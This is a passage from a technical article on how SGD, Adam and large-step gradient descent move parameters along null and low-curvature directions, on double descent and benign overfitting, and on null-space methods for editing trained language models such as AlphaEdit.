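A network can have noise in a direction where the Hessian has zero curvature. In the product model with target 1, setting a = b = 0.58 makes ab about 1/3. Along (1, 1), the Gauss–Newton matrix has curvature 2/3 and the error term contributes −2/3, so the Hessian has zero curvature. Any noise in the target still moves the parameters along (1, 1), because it is the only direction in which a small step changes the output to first order. Only the null directions of the Jacobian have no noise, because the gradient on each example is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows.

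In small-scale tests, Ignashin and colleagues trained a 386-parameter network on handwritten digits and a transformer with about 960 parameters on text by Shakespeare. The transformer had to replace each character with the next one in the alphabet. They started many SGD runs from each model's trained parameters, including 1,000 for the digits, and measured how far the runs spread along each eigenvector. In both models, the variance levelled off in high-curvature directions but was still growing in the flattest ones when the runs ended. The theory doesn't predict κ, so the comparison tests how the variance differs across directions but not its absolute size. Both networks have far fewer parameters than their data sets have constraints, so the rank bound doesn't guarantee that either has null directions.

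A larger test used a transformer with 6.6 million parameters and 50 runs at each of three learning rates, but it covered only the 20 directions of highest curvature. The variance levelled off at about ηκ/2, with κ estimated from the lowest learning rate. At η = 0.01, a standard approximation that treats SGD as continuous motion with random kicks gave values about 23% too low because it leaves out the term −ηλ² in the denominator, which matters here since ηλ is about 0.5. This is the objection in the paper's title, and it concerns directions of high curvature. The test could not cover the model's flat directions because the Hessian at the starting point had negative eigenvalues.

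Their theory also assumes that each minibatch is an independent draw. In ordinary training, each pass through the data uses every example once, in random order, so the deviations gᵢ − g cancel to first order over a full pass. In the café's first table, the two orderings in the first two rows lead to prices within 3 pence of each other, whereas drawing the same receipt twice can move a price by more than 30 pence. When Ignashin and colleagues switched the digit network to sampling without replacement, the variance fell sharply. Diffusion along near-null directions is therefore probably slower in ordinary training than their formula suggests.

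### Why noise and curvature go together

If the noise were equal in all directions, the parameters would vary most in the directions with the lowest curvature, as in the café example with added noise. According to Ignashin and colleagues' summary, Feng and Tu reported the opposite for SGD in 2021, with smaller fluctuations in directions with less curvature.

In a linear model near its best fit, the variance of single-example gradients along a direction v is

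d = (1/n) ∑ᵢ eᵢ²(φᵢ·v)²

The curvature is the same sum without the squared errors eᵢ². So d is at most the largest squared error times λ, and if the size of the errors is unrelated to the features, d is roughly the mean squared error times λ. A near-null direction has both little noise and little curvature because the examples hardly vary along it.

If d equals κλ, every constrained direction eventually reaches about the same variance, ηκ/2, but low-curvature directions take much longer. The table gives the variance as a percentage of ηκ/2, for η = 0.1 and minibatches that all have the same curvature.

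| Curvature λ | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 105% | 105% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 86% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At any given time, the variance is larger in directions with higher curvature, even though it is approaching nearly the same value in all the constrained directions. Ignashin and colleagues attribute Feng and Tu's result to runs that have not had time to settle.

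Measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest a second cause, which would persist after the runs had settled. They compared noise with curvature along the 1,000 eigenvectors of highest curvature within single fully connected layers of trained networks, and found that the noise variance was proportional to a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared loss, as in the linear formula, but reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. The long-run variance is approximately ηd/(2λ), so with an exponent of 1.4 it grows as λ^0.4 and is about six times as large in a direction with 100 times the curvature. The 6.6-million-parameter test could not have detected this because its 20 curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8, over which λ^0.4 changes by about 8%.

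Zhang and colleagues argue against the common assumption that noise and curvature are proportional under cross-entropy. One of their arguments is that doubling the loss doubles every curvature but quadruples the variance of the gradient, so any constant of proportionality depends on the scale of the loss. In their analysis, curvature is an average over examples, while noise is related to the average of the squared curvatures of individual examples. If none of the individual curvatures is negative, noise scales as a power of curvature with an exponent between 1 and 2.

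Under cross-entropy, the examples with the largest individual curvatures were also best aligned with the network's main high-curvature directions. When Zhang and colleagues set the largest eigenvalue of every example to the same value, the cross-entropy exponent fell towards 1, while the results for squared loss hardly changed. They did not settle why the alignment occurs.

The exponents differ between layers, so a whole network may not follow a single power law. Zhang and colleagues also excluded the smallest eigenvalues from their fits, so the fits do not measure how much noise remains in near-null directions.

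### Drift along a curved set

On a curved zero-loss set, noise can move the parameters a long way even though it has no component along the set. Suppose the product model ab is trained on two examples with the same input and targets of 0.9 and 1.1. The average loss is lowest on the hyperbola ab = 1. Full-batch gradient descent stops there, but a minibatch of one example still has an error of about 0.1, positive or negative. This is *label noise*, random variation in the targets that the model cannot fit.

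As under full-batch gradient descent, a step with error e multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e². This factor has no term proportional to e, so to first order the noise only moves the parameters back and forth across the valley. The term in e² always has the same sign, so its effects do not average out. If the label noise has variance σ², then a² − b² shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(η²σ²) steps. Starting from (2, ½) with η = 0.1, the average position is approximately:

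| Steps | a | b | Total curvature a² + b² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 2.31 |
| 20,000 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 2.04 |
| 30,000 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 |

The parameters approach (1, 1), the lowest-curvature point on this branch of the hyperbola. Label noise shrinks a² − b² in the same way as weight decay of strength ησ²/2, but without pulling the product ab below 1. The drift continues even when the two examples are used alternately, because the factor 1 − η²e² depends only on the size of the error, not its sign.

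If both targets were exactly 1, the errors would shrink to zero and the drift would stop, so a² − b² would change only in the steps before the fit.

The same reasoning applies to larger models. Fluctuations with variance V in a direction with curvature λ raise the average loss by ½λV. With label noise and one example per step, the variance of the gradient is σ²λ, so V is about ησ²/2 in every constrained direction. Adding these contributions gives an average extra loss of

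(ησ²/4) × (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the *trace* of the Hessian, or the total curvature. On average, SGD moves along the zero-loss set towards places where this extra loss is lower. The extra loss is proportional to η, and each step multiplies the slope of that loss by η, so the movement per step is proportional to η². With minibatches of size B, σ²/B replaces σ².

Li, Wang and Arora proved a general version of this result in 2021. As Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) restate it in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, the theorem concerns a smooth surface of minima on which the number of positive curvatures stays constant. SGD with a small learning rate takes roughly 1/η steps to get close to the surface and then moves along it over roughly 1/η² steps. With η = 0.001, for example, these are thousands of steps and millions of steps. The movement has two parts: random diffusion, caused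 by any noise that points along the surface, and a steady drift. The drift lowers

½(λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + …)

treating the variances V₁, V₂ and so on as fixed at their current values. (The full formula also includes correlations between directions.) If the covariance of the noise is proportional to the Hessian, as it is for label noise in a model with one output, the drift lowers the trace. There is then no diffusion along the surface, because the Hessian has no curvature in those directions.

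The theorem therefore extends the linear result. As in the linear case, label noise under squared loss has no component along a null direction at points on the surface. The parameters move along the surface because the null directions change direction as the noise pushes the parameters off it, so successive displacements do not quite cancel.

Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with a preference for low curvature. Bradley and colleagues trained two convolutional networks at a range of temperatures T, then continued training each at a very low temperature to find the nearest minimum. They measured the curvature along the line from this minimum to a nearby minimum of the test loss. In both networks, this curvature was lower after training at higher temperatures. However, runs at different temperatures may reach different valleys, so the experiment doesn't isolate movement along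 a single zero-loss set.

### A different optimiser, a different destination

Adam also drifts along the zero-loss set, but it can drift towards a different part. Li and colleagues prove that under label noise Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries. In the product model at an exact fit, the diagonal entries are b² and a², so Adam lowers |a| + |b| and SGD lowers a² + b². Both quantities are smallest at a = b, so the two methods end in the same place in this model.

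SGD and Adam behave differently in a small variation on the café's first example. Suppose the customer has one receipt, for a coffee and a bun totalling £2, and writes the prices as u₁² and u₂² so that neither can be negative. The exact fits form the circle u₁² + u₂² = 2. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are 4u₁² and 4u₂², which add up to 8 everywhere on the circle, so SGD with a noisy total does not drift systematically along it. The sum of their square roots is 4 when both items cost £1 and 2.83 when one of them is free. Adam tends to reduce this sum, so it lowers the price of the cheaper item towards zero and raises the other towards £2.

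A preference for setting parameters to zero helps if the true solution has many zeros. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a similar kind of model, Adam recovered such solutions from less data than SGD needed, but it had no advantage when the true solution was a low-rank matrix. In their theory, momentum does not change which solution training reaches.

The result assumes that Adam's running average of squared gradients changes as slowly as the parameters drift, over roughly 1/η² steps. With η = 0.0003 that is about 11 million steps, while a common setting of Adam averages over about 1,000, which limits how directly the result applies to ordinary training.

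### When noise leads to higher curvature

Even plain SGD does not necessarily move towards low curvature. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier results that SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the mean squared length of the minibatch gradient. With one output, label noise and one example per step, the added term is (ησ²/4) times the trace, as above. With several outputs, the added term may not be proportional to the trace, because the size of the gradient depends on how noisy each output is and the curvature doesn't.

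They solve this minimisation exactly for networks with only linear layers. The solution has the lowest total curvature if and only if the label noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs. For example, with two unit-variance inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that should reproduce the inputs, the lowest possible total curvature is 8. Their formula gives 8 when the two outputs are equally noisy, about 18.7 when the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, and about 146 when it has 100 times.

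In this example, each hidden unit ends up carrying the signal for one output, but weights connect it to both, so its activation multiplies the noise from both. For the unit that serves the quiet output, SGD reduces the total noise by making the activation small and the outgoing weight large. The large outgoing weight makes the loss very sensitive to the incoming weight, so the curvature rises.

Xu and colleagues find the minimum of their approximate objective without following the training steps. But the argument used for a² − b² leads to the same end point. For a hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight 1/w, the first-order effects of noise on w² − 1/w² cancel. If σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise variances of the two outputs and the unit serves the first, each step changes this difference on average by

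η²(2σ₁²/w² − (σ₁² + σ₂²)w²)

The change is zero when w⁴ = 2σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). If both outputs have equal noise, w is 1 and the layers are balanced. If the noise on the first output has a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise on the second, w is about 0.38 and the outgoing weight is about 2.7.

In the authors' experiments, curvature also rose with unequal label noise in ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The rise stopped when they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training. They suggest language models may behave this way, because some words are much easier to predict than others, but they did not test this on a real language model.

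These results are consistent with Li, Wang and Arora's theorem, in which the drift lowers the trace of the Hessian only if the noise is proportional to the Hessian. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier proofs that label noise leads to flatter minima all concern models with a single output, where the noise cannot differ between outputs. So whether SGD moves towards flat minima depends on the data as well as the algorithm.

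### Large steps without noise

Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, but errors can persist if the learning rate is too large for the curvature across the valley. In the product model, the error near the hyperbola grows when η exceeds 2/(a² + b²). Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², so these errors move the parameters along the valley just as label noise does.

Suppose training starts at (2, 0.51) with η = 0.6. The curvature is about 4.26, above the stability limit of 2/η = 3.33. The error starts at 0.02, changes sign at every step and reaches −0.79 after nine steps. By then the parameters have moved far enough along the valley for the curvature to fall below the limit. The oscillation dies out, and training ends near (1.42, 0.70), where the curvature is 2.52. With very small steps from the same start, training would have ended close to (2, ½), where the curvature is 4.25.

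MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima*, proved that a broad class of squared-loss problems behaves similarly near the flattest exact fits. Let λ₁ be the largest curvature, y the displacement across the zero-loss set in that direction and x the position along the set. In suitable coordinates, and leaving out smaller terms, each step has the form

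y ← (1 − ηλ₁)y + y³

x ← x − ζy²∇λ₁

where ζ is positive and ∇λ₁ is the gradient of λ₁ along the set. When ηλ₁ is near 2, y changes sign at every step. The position x moves towards lower λ₁ at a rate proportional to y², which does not depend on the sign of y.

The outcome depends on λ*, the lowest value of λ₁ on the nearby part of the set:

| Learning rate | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below 2/λ* | The oscillation dies out and training usually stops before the flattest fit |
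| Exactly 2/λ* | Training converges to a flattest fit, with an error that shrinks only as 1/√t |
| Slightly above 2/λ* | Training settles into jumping between two points on either side of a flattest fit |

In the product model λ* is 2, so the boundary is at η = 1, and the run with η = 0.6 belongs to the first row.

Large steps lower the largest curvature, while label noise in a model with one output lowers the sum of all the curvatures. The product model has only one constrained direction, so its largest curvature equals the sum. In a model with many constrained directions, large steps and label noise can move the model toward different points on the zero-loss set.

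MacDonald and Vidal assume that the Jacobian has full rank on the zero-loss set and that a single direction has the largest curvature. They show that these assumptions, and their more technical ones, hold for products of several matrices under mild conditions. Their theorems apply only near the flattest fits. In practice, the largest curvature of a network under full-batch gradient descent often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. MacDonald and Vidal do not believe their results explain this behaviour, except at the very end of training.

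## When null directions change predictions on new data

All exact fits of a linear model give the same predictions on the training data. They give different predictions for a new example only if that example has a component along a null direction. How often that happens depends on the population covariance Σ, which the training data determine only in part.

### The error of an exact fit

Let θ* be the parameters that generated the answers, and suppose for now that the answers contain no noise. An exact fit θ makes the same training predictions as θ*, so the difference v = θ − θ* is a null vector of C. On a new example with feature vector φ, the prediction is wrong by φ·v. The expected squared error is

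E[(φ·v)²] = vᵀΣv

This error is zero only if new examples, like the training examples, have no component along v.

In the café, the true prices are (1, 2, 1) and the minimum-norm prices are (1/3, 4/3, 5/3), so v is −2/3 times (1, 1, −1). A new customer orders a coffee and a bun, or (1, 1, 0). The correct total is £3, but the minimum-norm prices give 5/3, or about £1.67. To see where this figure comes from, split the order into three parts:

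(1, 1, 0) = ⅓(1, 0, 1) + ⅓(0, 1, 1) + ⅔(1, 1, −1)

The first part is a third of the first receipt and the second part is a third of the second, so they contribute a third of each receipt's total, £0.67 and £1. The last part lies along the null direction. Its true value is £1.33, but its value under the minimum-norm prices is zero.

If customers buy each item independently with probability ½, vᵀΣv is 4/9, so the typical error is 67 pence. But if every coffee and every bun comes with one juice and the café never sells juice separately, nobody can order (1, 1, 0), and the same wrong prices predict every bill correctly.

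Gradient descent leaves the null part of the starting point θ₀ unchanged, so v is the null part of θ₀ − θ*. For training from zero, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write the error as θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*, where Π projects onto the null space of C. Because Cv = 0, the error also equals vᵀ(Σ − C)v, so it is at most the squared length of v times the largest difference between Σ and C in any direction. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, this difference can be small even when n is far below p, and the null part then adds little error.

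### Random features and the starting point

Suppose the features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/p, so that a feature vector has a squared length of about 1. Let the true parameters have variance τ² and the starting parameters have variance τ₀². The null space has p − n dimensions, so the average squared length of v is (p − n)(τ₀² + τ²). Since Σ is the identity matrix divided by p, the expected error is

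(τ₀² + τ²)(1 − n/p)

For models trained with the best penalty on low-noise data, Advani and Saxe give the error as this formula plus the variance of the noise in the new answers. An exact fit to noise-free data has the same error.

With n/p = 0.5, τ² = 1 and no noise, the error on new examples is 0.5 if training starts from zero and 1.0 if the starting parameters also have variance 1. The randomly started model fits every training example exactly, but its error on new examples is the same as that of a model that always predicts zero.

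The starting point matters less as the amount of data grows. The table gives the errors from Advani and Saxe's full formula for answers with a noise variance of 0.01, using the best penalty in each case. These errors include the noise in the new answers.

| n/p | Start from zero | Start with variance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At n = p there are no null directions, but the curvature in some directions is so small that fitting the data fully along them would also fit a lot of noise. The best compromise keeps part of the starting point in those directions. Stopping gradient descent early works almost as well as using the best penalty. When training started from zero in Advani and Saxe's comparison, the error from early stopping was never more than 3% higher than with the best penalty.

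Adding a second layer changes how the starting point affects the final fit. *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2022) studies networks that multiply a vector of output weights by a matrix of input weights. If gradient flow starts with the two layers balanced, the final fit is the minimum-norm solution plus a multiple of the null part of the starting function. Unlike in a one-layer model, that multiple depends on the data. The starting point still affects only the null part of the fit, so it does not change the error caused by label noise. A start close to the right answer lowers the test error, but a random start that is equally likely to point in either direction does no better on average than the minimum-norm solution.

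### The error peak near n = p

Noise in the training answers affects only the constrained directions. In an exact fit, it adds

σ²/(nλ) × (the curvature of Σ along the same direction)

to the expected error for each eigenvector of C with positive λ. A tiny positive λ makes this term huge. An exact zero contributes nothing, because the fit never uses the data to set the parameters in that direction.

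If the total on the café's nearly redundant third receipt is 5 pence too high, an exact fit overprices the coffee and the bun by 50 pence each, so the prediction for the two together is £1 too high. Without that receipt, the prediction is £1.33 too low. If the receipt's total is off by 10 pence, the prediction is off by £2, so it would be more accurate to leave the receipt out.

For random features, Hastie and colleagues add up these terms using the Marchenko–Pastur law. If training starts from zero and p is greater than n, the error is

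τ²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(p/n − 1)

When p is less than n, the first term is zero and the second becomes σ²(p/n)/(1 − p/n). The table uses τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, and it leaves out the noise in the new answers, which no model can predict.

| p/n | Error from null directions | Error from label noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
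| 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

The error rises without limit as p approaches n from either side. It falls again as p increases past n, a pattern known as *double descent*. Adding parameters beyond n raises the smallest positive curvature, so the fit amplifies noise less. Hastie and colleagues also explain the fall by noting that, with more features, the minimum-norm solution can reproduce the same noisy answers with smaller parameters. But the null space also grows and contains more of the true rule. In this example, the best trade-off between these effects above n is at p/n ≈ 1.8, where the error is still more than three times the error at p/n = 0.5.

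A peak can also appear without any label noise. Kuzborskij and colleagues ran gradient descent on 20 noise-free examples with between 1 and 100 features, and the test error peaked at 20 features. An exact fit to noise-free data would have no error at p = n, so the formula above cannot explain this peak. It arose because the smallest positive curvature was so low that gradient descent had not yet fitted that direction when training stopped. With label noise, the peak is higher and longer training does not remove it.

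### When more parameters help

In the random-feature example, extra features make the rule harder to find because the rule's strength is spread evenly over all of them. In other problems, extra features carry information about the same few underlying quantities. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case where each feature is a noisy reading of a few hidden variables, and the answer depends on those variables. Averaging many readings cancels their noise. The true parameters then lie along the directions in which the features vary most, which a modest number of examples determines well. The null directions consist mostly of differences between readings of the same thing, and the answer does not depend on these differences. For natural settings of this model, the error keeps falling as p grows past n and is lowest for the largest models.

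Advani and Saxe looked for the same behaviour in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They trained the networks on 300 examples generated by a 30-unit network, with noise as strong as the signal. When only the output weights could change, *overtraining*, the rise in test error as training continues past its best point, was worst at about 300 hidden units. When both layers could change, it was worst at about 300 weights in total, which takes only 19 hidden units. Both peaks fit the linear theory, but the error in the fully trained network levelled off where the theory predicts unlimited growth.

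Networks with thousands of hidden units did best when training stopped at the right moment. When training ran to the end, small networks did best, with about 60 hidden units if the first layer was fixed and about 5 if both layers were trained. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the largest network with a fixed first layer, which had 16,326 units, did best even without early stopping. So the advantage of a very large network depended on clean data or early stopping. A test on 1,024 images of handwritten 7s and 9s showed a similar but weaker peak, and the largest networks again did best. Those runs were much shorter, so they are weaker evidence about what happens after complete training.

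### Fitting noise without harm

A model that fits noisy answers exactly reproduces all the noise in the training set, but under some conditions this barely harms its predictions on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) derives these conditions for the minimum-norm solution. They depend on Σ, which has eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …

A simple case that Chatterji and colleagues use shows the mechanism. Suppose k main directions have population curvature 1, and all the others have a much smaller curvature ε. The Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ is the sum of a part from the main directions and a part from the minor ones. If there are far more minor directions than examples, the second part is close to εp times the identity, as it would be for random features. Weight decay of strength α changes the formula for the fit in the same way, by adding nα times the identity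 to the Gram matrix. The minor directions therefore act on the main ones like weight decay with

α = εp/n

This leaves an error on each training example, including noise, which the minor directions correct exactly. Each correction is the sum of thousands of tiny contributions that all have the same sign on the training example that produced it, but have random signs on a new example and nearly cancel.

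The table shows three versions with n = 1,000 and k = 10. The figures are approximations from Hastie and colleagues' formulas for general Σ.

| p | ε | Share of the main effects that the fit keeps | Error from label noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 91% | 0.02σ² |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | nearly 100% | σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.01σ² |

With 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.001, the exact fit is nearly harmless. With 2,000 parameters, there are too few minor directions to spread the noise over. With ε = 0.1, there are enough directions, but they vary so much that they act like very strong weight decay and remove most of the rule.

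The general theorem uses two measures of how many minor directions there are. For the directions after the first k, let

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …)

If m directions remain and they all have the same curvature, both measures equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed constant times n. If k* is small compared with n, then, up to constant factors, label noise adds

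σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected error. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if three ratios tend to zero as n grows, with the largest eigenvalue of Σ held at 1:

- r₀/n, so that the data determine the rule. This r₀ is the effective rank of Σ, which also controls how close C is to Σ.
- k*/n, so that there are few main directions per example.
- n/R_{k*}, so that there are many more minor directions than examples.

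The first condition limits the total variation, while the third requires a lot of small variation, so they are hard to satisfy together. If Σ is fixed and has infinitely many eigenvalues, very few spectra satisfy both. Eigenvalues that follow a power law such as 1/i² fall too fast, and eigenvalues of 1/i have an infinite sum. A sequence just between them, such as 1/(i ln²(i + 1)), works. Many more spectra qualify when p is finite and grows faster than n. Even if the main eigenvalues fall exponentially, adding the same small variance ε to every feature is enough, provided that εp is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

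The model fits the label noise using combinations of minor directions that the training data constrain, not the null directions of C. But fitting the noise harmlessly requires far more parameters than examples, so such a model always has many null directions.

Bartlett and colleagues do not claim that their theorem explains neural networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training. Their features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and the eigenvalues of the feature covariance can fall slowly. But the theorem assumes that the features are linear mixtures of independent random variables, which these derivatives are not.

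### Sample size and learned representations

Two models trained on different samples also have different null directions, so they can learn different parts of the same rule. Umar and Laio studied how this affects a network's *representation*, the activations of its hidden units. They trained pairs of networks on independent data sets and measured whether inputs close together in one network's representation were also close together in the other's.

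For two-layer linear networks, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. With p inputs and a signal-to-noise ratio S = τ²/σ², it is

(n/p) × S / (S + 1/(1 − n/p)) when n is less than p

S / (S + 1/(n/p − 1)) when n is greater than p

At S = 5, the correlation is 0.36 at n/p = 0.5, zero at n = p, and 0.83 at n/p = 2. It falls to zero at n = p because each network amplifies the noise in its own data, which also causes the peak in test error. The factor n/p in the first formula comes from the null directions. Each network recovers only the part of the rule in the span of its own examples, and two random spans of this size overlap by a fraction n/p. Without label noise, the correlation is exactly n/p when n < p.

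Simulations gave the same overall pattern for ReLU networks on artificial data and for image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Agreement was lowest near the point where the networks could only just fit their data, though in the ReLU networks it didn't drop to zero there. Agreement also fell as label noise increased.

Umar and Laio conclude that agreement between representations is distinct from test error, but some of their evidence depends on measuring error in absolute terms. With far fewer examples than parameters, a stronger signal made the networks agree more but raised their test error. A stronger signal also means larger answers, and the null part of a larger rule causes a larger absolute error. Relative to the size of the answers, the predictions were no worse. The evidence is better above n = p, where networks with the same test error agreed more when the signal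 was stronger.

### Are zero-curvature directions irrelevant?

Bradley and colleagues argue that zero-curvature directions have no effect on test performance near a minimum of the training loss, and suggest that weight decay makes them "essentially irrelevant". Their reasoning starts from an approximation for the test loss at the trained parameters. It equals the loss at a nearby minimum of the test loss plus

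½sᵀHs

where s is the shift from one minimum to the other and H is the Hessian of the test loss. A direction with zero curvature in H drops out of this term.

To reach the conclusion about training, they assume in an appendix that the curved directions are the same everywhere and for both the training and test losses. Every null direction of the training loss is then also null for the test loss, and the conclusion follows. They acknowledge that the assumption fails in general but maintain that the local conclusion about test performance still holds.

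A null direction can be safely discarded only if it is null for the test loss. Suppose the test set is a single order, a coffee and a bun for £3. The shift from the minimum-norm prices to the true ones is 2/3 times (1, 1, −1), which is a null vector of the training loss but changes the test prediction by £1.33. ½sᵀHs is therefore 8/9, which is the entire test loss. For models with more parameters than examples, Bradley and colleagues keep only the part of the shift that lies in the span of the test gradients. In the café example this part is (2/3, 2/3, 0), which again gives 8/9. Their formula is correct, but it discards directions that are null on the test set and keeps those that are null only on the training set.

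The argument still fails with weight decay, which drives the null part of the parameters to zero. Setting it to zero is also a guess about the answer, and in the café example that guess causes the £1.33 error.

The assumption of shared curved directions holds when C has the same rank as Σ, because the training examples then cover every direction in which new examples can vary. It also holds for null directions that come from a model's architecture, such as the rescaling of a and b in the model with output abx. It usually fails when the null directions come from having too few examples. With random features and p = 4n, on average three quarters of the squared length of a new feature vector lies in the null space of C.

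In a network, the derivatives of the output on a new input take the place of φ, so even an arbitrarily small step along a null direction of the training Jacobian can change predictions on new data. For example, the input parameters for a token that never appears in the fine-tuning text affect predictions on any new text that contains it.

Bradley and colleagues' experiments on two image classifiers do not test whether null directions change predictions on new data. Curvature along the line between the training and test minima accounted for much of the test loss. But the training loss was also curved along that line, and in one network it was more curved than the test loss, so the line was not a null direction of training.

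## Changing trained models along null directions

If moving a model's weights along null directions does not affect its fit to the data, it should be possible to change a trained model along those directions while preserving the rest of its behaviour. Researchers have tried this in two ways. Some edit the weights of single layers, where the algebra of linear models holds exactly. Others move all the weights of a network together, which requires following a curved set of solutions.

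### Editing a single layer

Most layers of a network multiply their input by a matrix of weights W. Let the columns of a matrix K be *stored inputs*, the activations that reach this layer on text where the model should not change. An edit replaces W with W + Δ, and the layer's outputs on the stored inputs become

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

If ΔK = 0, these outputs stay the same, and so does everything that later layers compute from them. This means each row of Δ is at right angles to every stored input, which is the condition for a null direction in the café example. Because a layer's output is linear in its own weights, the result holds for an update of any size. A straight step along a null direction of a whole network may still change the network's outputs, because the Jacobian changes along the way.

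In the café, a customer with the minimum-norm prices can correct the total for a coffee and a bun from £1.67 to £3 by moving the prices 2/3 along (1, 1, −1), and the new prices still match both receipts. The same edit lowers the predicted price of a juice alone from £1.67 to £1, because the stored receipts don't determine it.

Researchers first used this idea in continual learning, where a network should learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. The Adam-NSCL method computes the covariance of each layer's inputs on the earlier tasks. It then multiplies each gradient by a projector, a matrix that keeps only the part of the gradient in the null space of that covariance (*Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning*, 2021).

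In practice the null space is approximate, so some forgetting remains. *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a software library for continual learning, defines it as the directions whose singular values are at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one. If the multiple is 1 or more, this rule always selects at least one direction, even when no singular value is zero. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reports that Adam-NSCL lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks over ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, and about 7 points over 25 tasks made from another set of small photographs.

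### How AlphaEdit works

Language models store many facts that go out of date, and retraining a model to correct one of them takes a lot of compute. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat a matrix in a middle layer as a memory. The matrix's input at the end of a name, such as "Eiffel Tower", acts as a lookup key, and the output encodes the facts stored about the tower. To change a fact, these methods change the output for that key.

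The method introduced in *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a null-space projection:

1. Run a large sample of text through the model and store the inputs that reach the matrix. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, give 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as an example. Call the matrix of stored inputs K₀.
2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ, which is the uncentred covariance of the inputs up to a constant factor, and find its eigenvectors.
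3. Collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie below a threshold ε, such as 0.02, as the columns of a matrix U. The projector is P = UUᵀ.
4. Among updates confined to these directions, find the one that best produces the new fact, with one penalty on the size of the update and another on changes to facts edited earlier.

For a single edit with input k, let r be the difference between the desired output and the current one. With a size penalty of strength α and no earlier edits, the update is

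Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk + α)

The update produces a fraction kᵀPk/(kᵀPk + α) of the desired change. In the café example, setting α = 0 gives the move of 2/3 along (1, 1, −1).

If the eigenvalues in step 3 were exactly zero, the edit would not change the outputs on any of the stored inputs. The matrices that AlphaEdit changes in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, take inputs with 14,336 components, so the rank bound guarantees null directions only when there are fewer than 14,336 stored inputs. AlphaEdit uses 100,000, and *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank. When it does, the "null space" is a set of near-null directions, and the threshold determines how many there are.

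The damage to the stored outputs depends on the eigenvalues of those directions. If d_j is the length of the part of Δ along the j-th eigenvector, then

|ΔK₀|² = λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … ≤ ε|Δ|²

where |·|² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. With ε = 0.02, the total change in the stored outputs is at most 14% of the length of the update. Lowering the threshold reduces this limit, but so does anything that keeps the update small.

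The café's third receipt is for a coffee, a bun and 1.9 glasses of juice. With all three receipts stored, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.001, well below 0.02, and its direction is roughly (1, 1, −1.03). Raising the combined price of a coffee and a bun by £1.33 along this direction changes each stored total by about 2 pence. Ten such edits would change each total by more than 20 pence.

### Results after thousands of edits

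AlphaEdit works well for the first few thousand edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, on a benchmark of deliberately false facts. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last two columns give the score on related facts that should not have changed.

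| Model | Successful edits | Successful when reworded | Related facts, before | Related facts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 93% | 89% | 69% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 96% | 83% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 89% | 84% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 48% | 86% | 55% |

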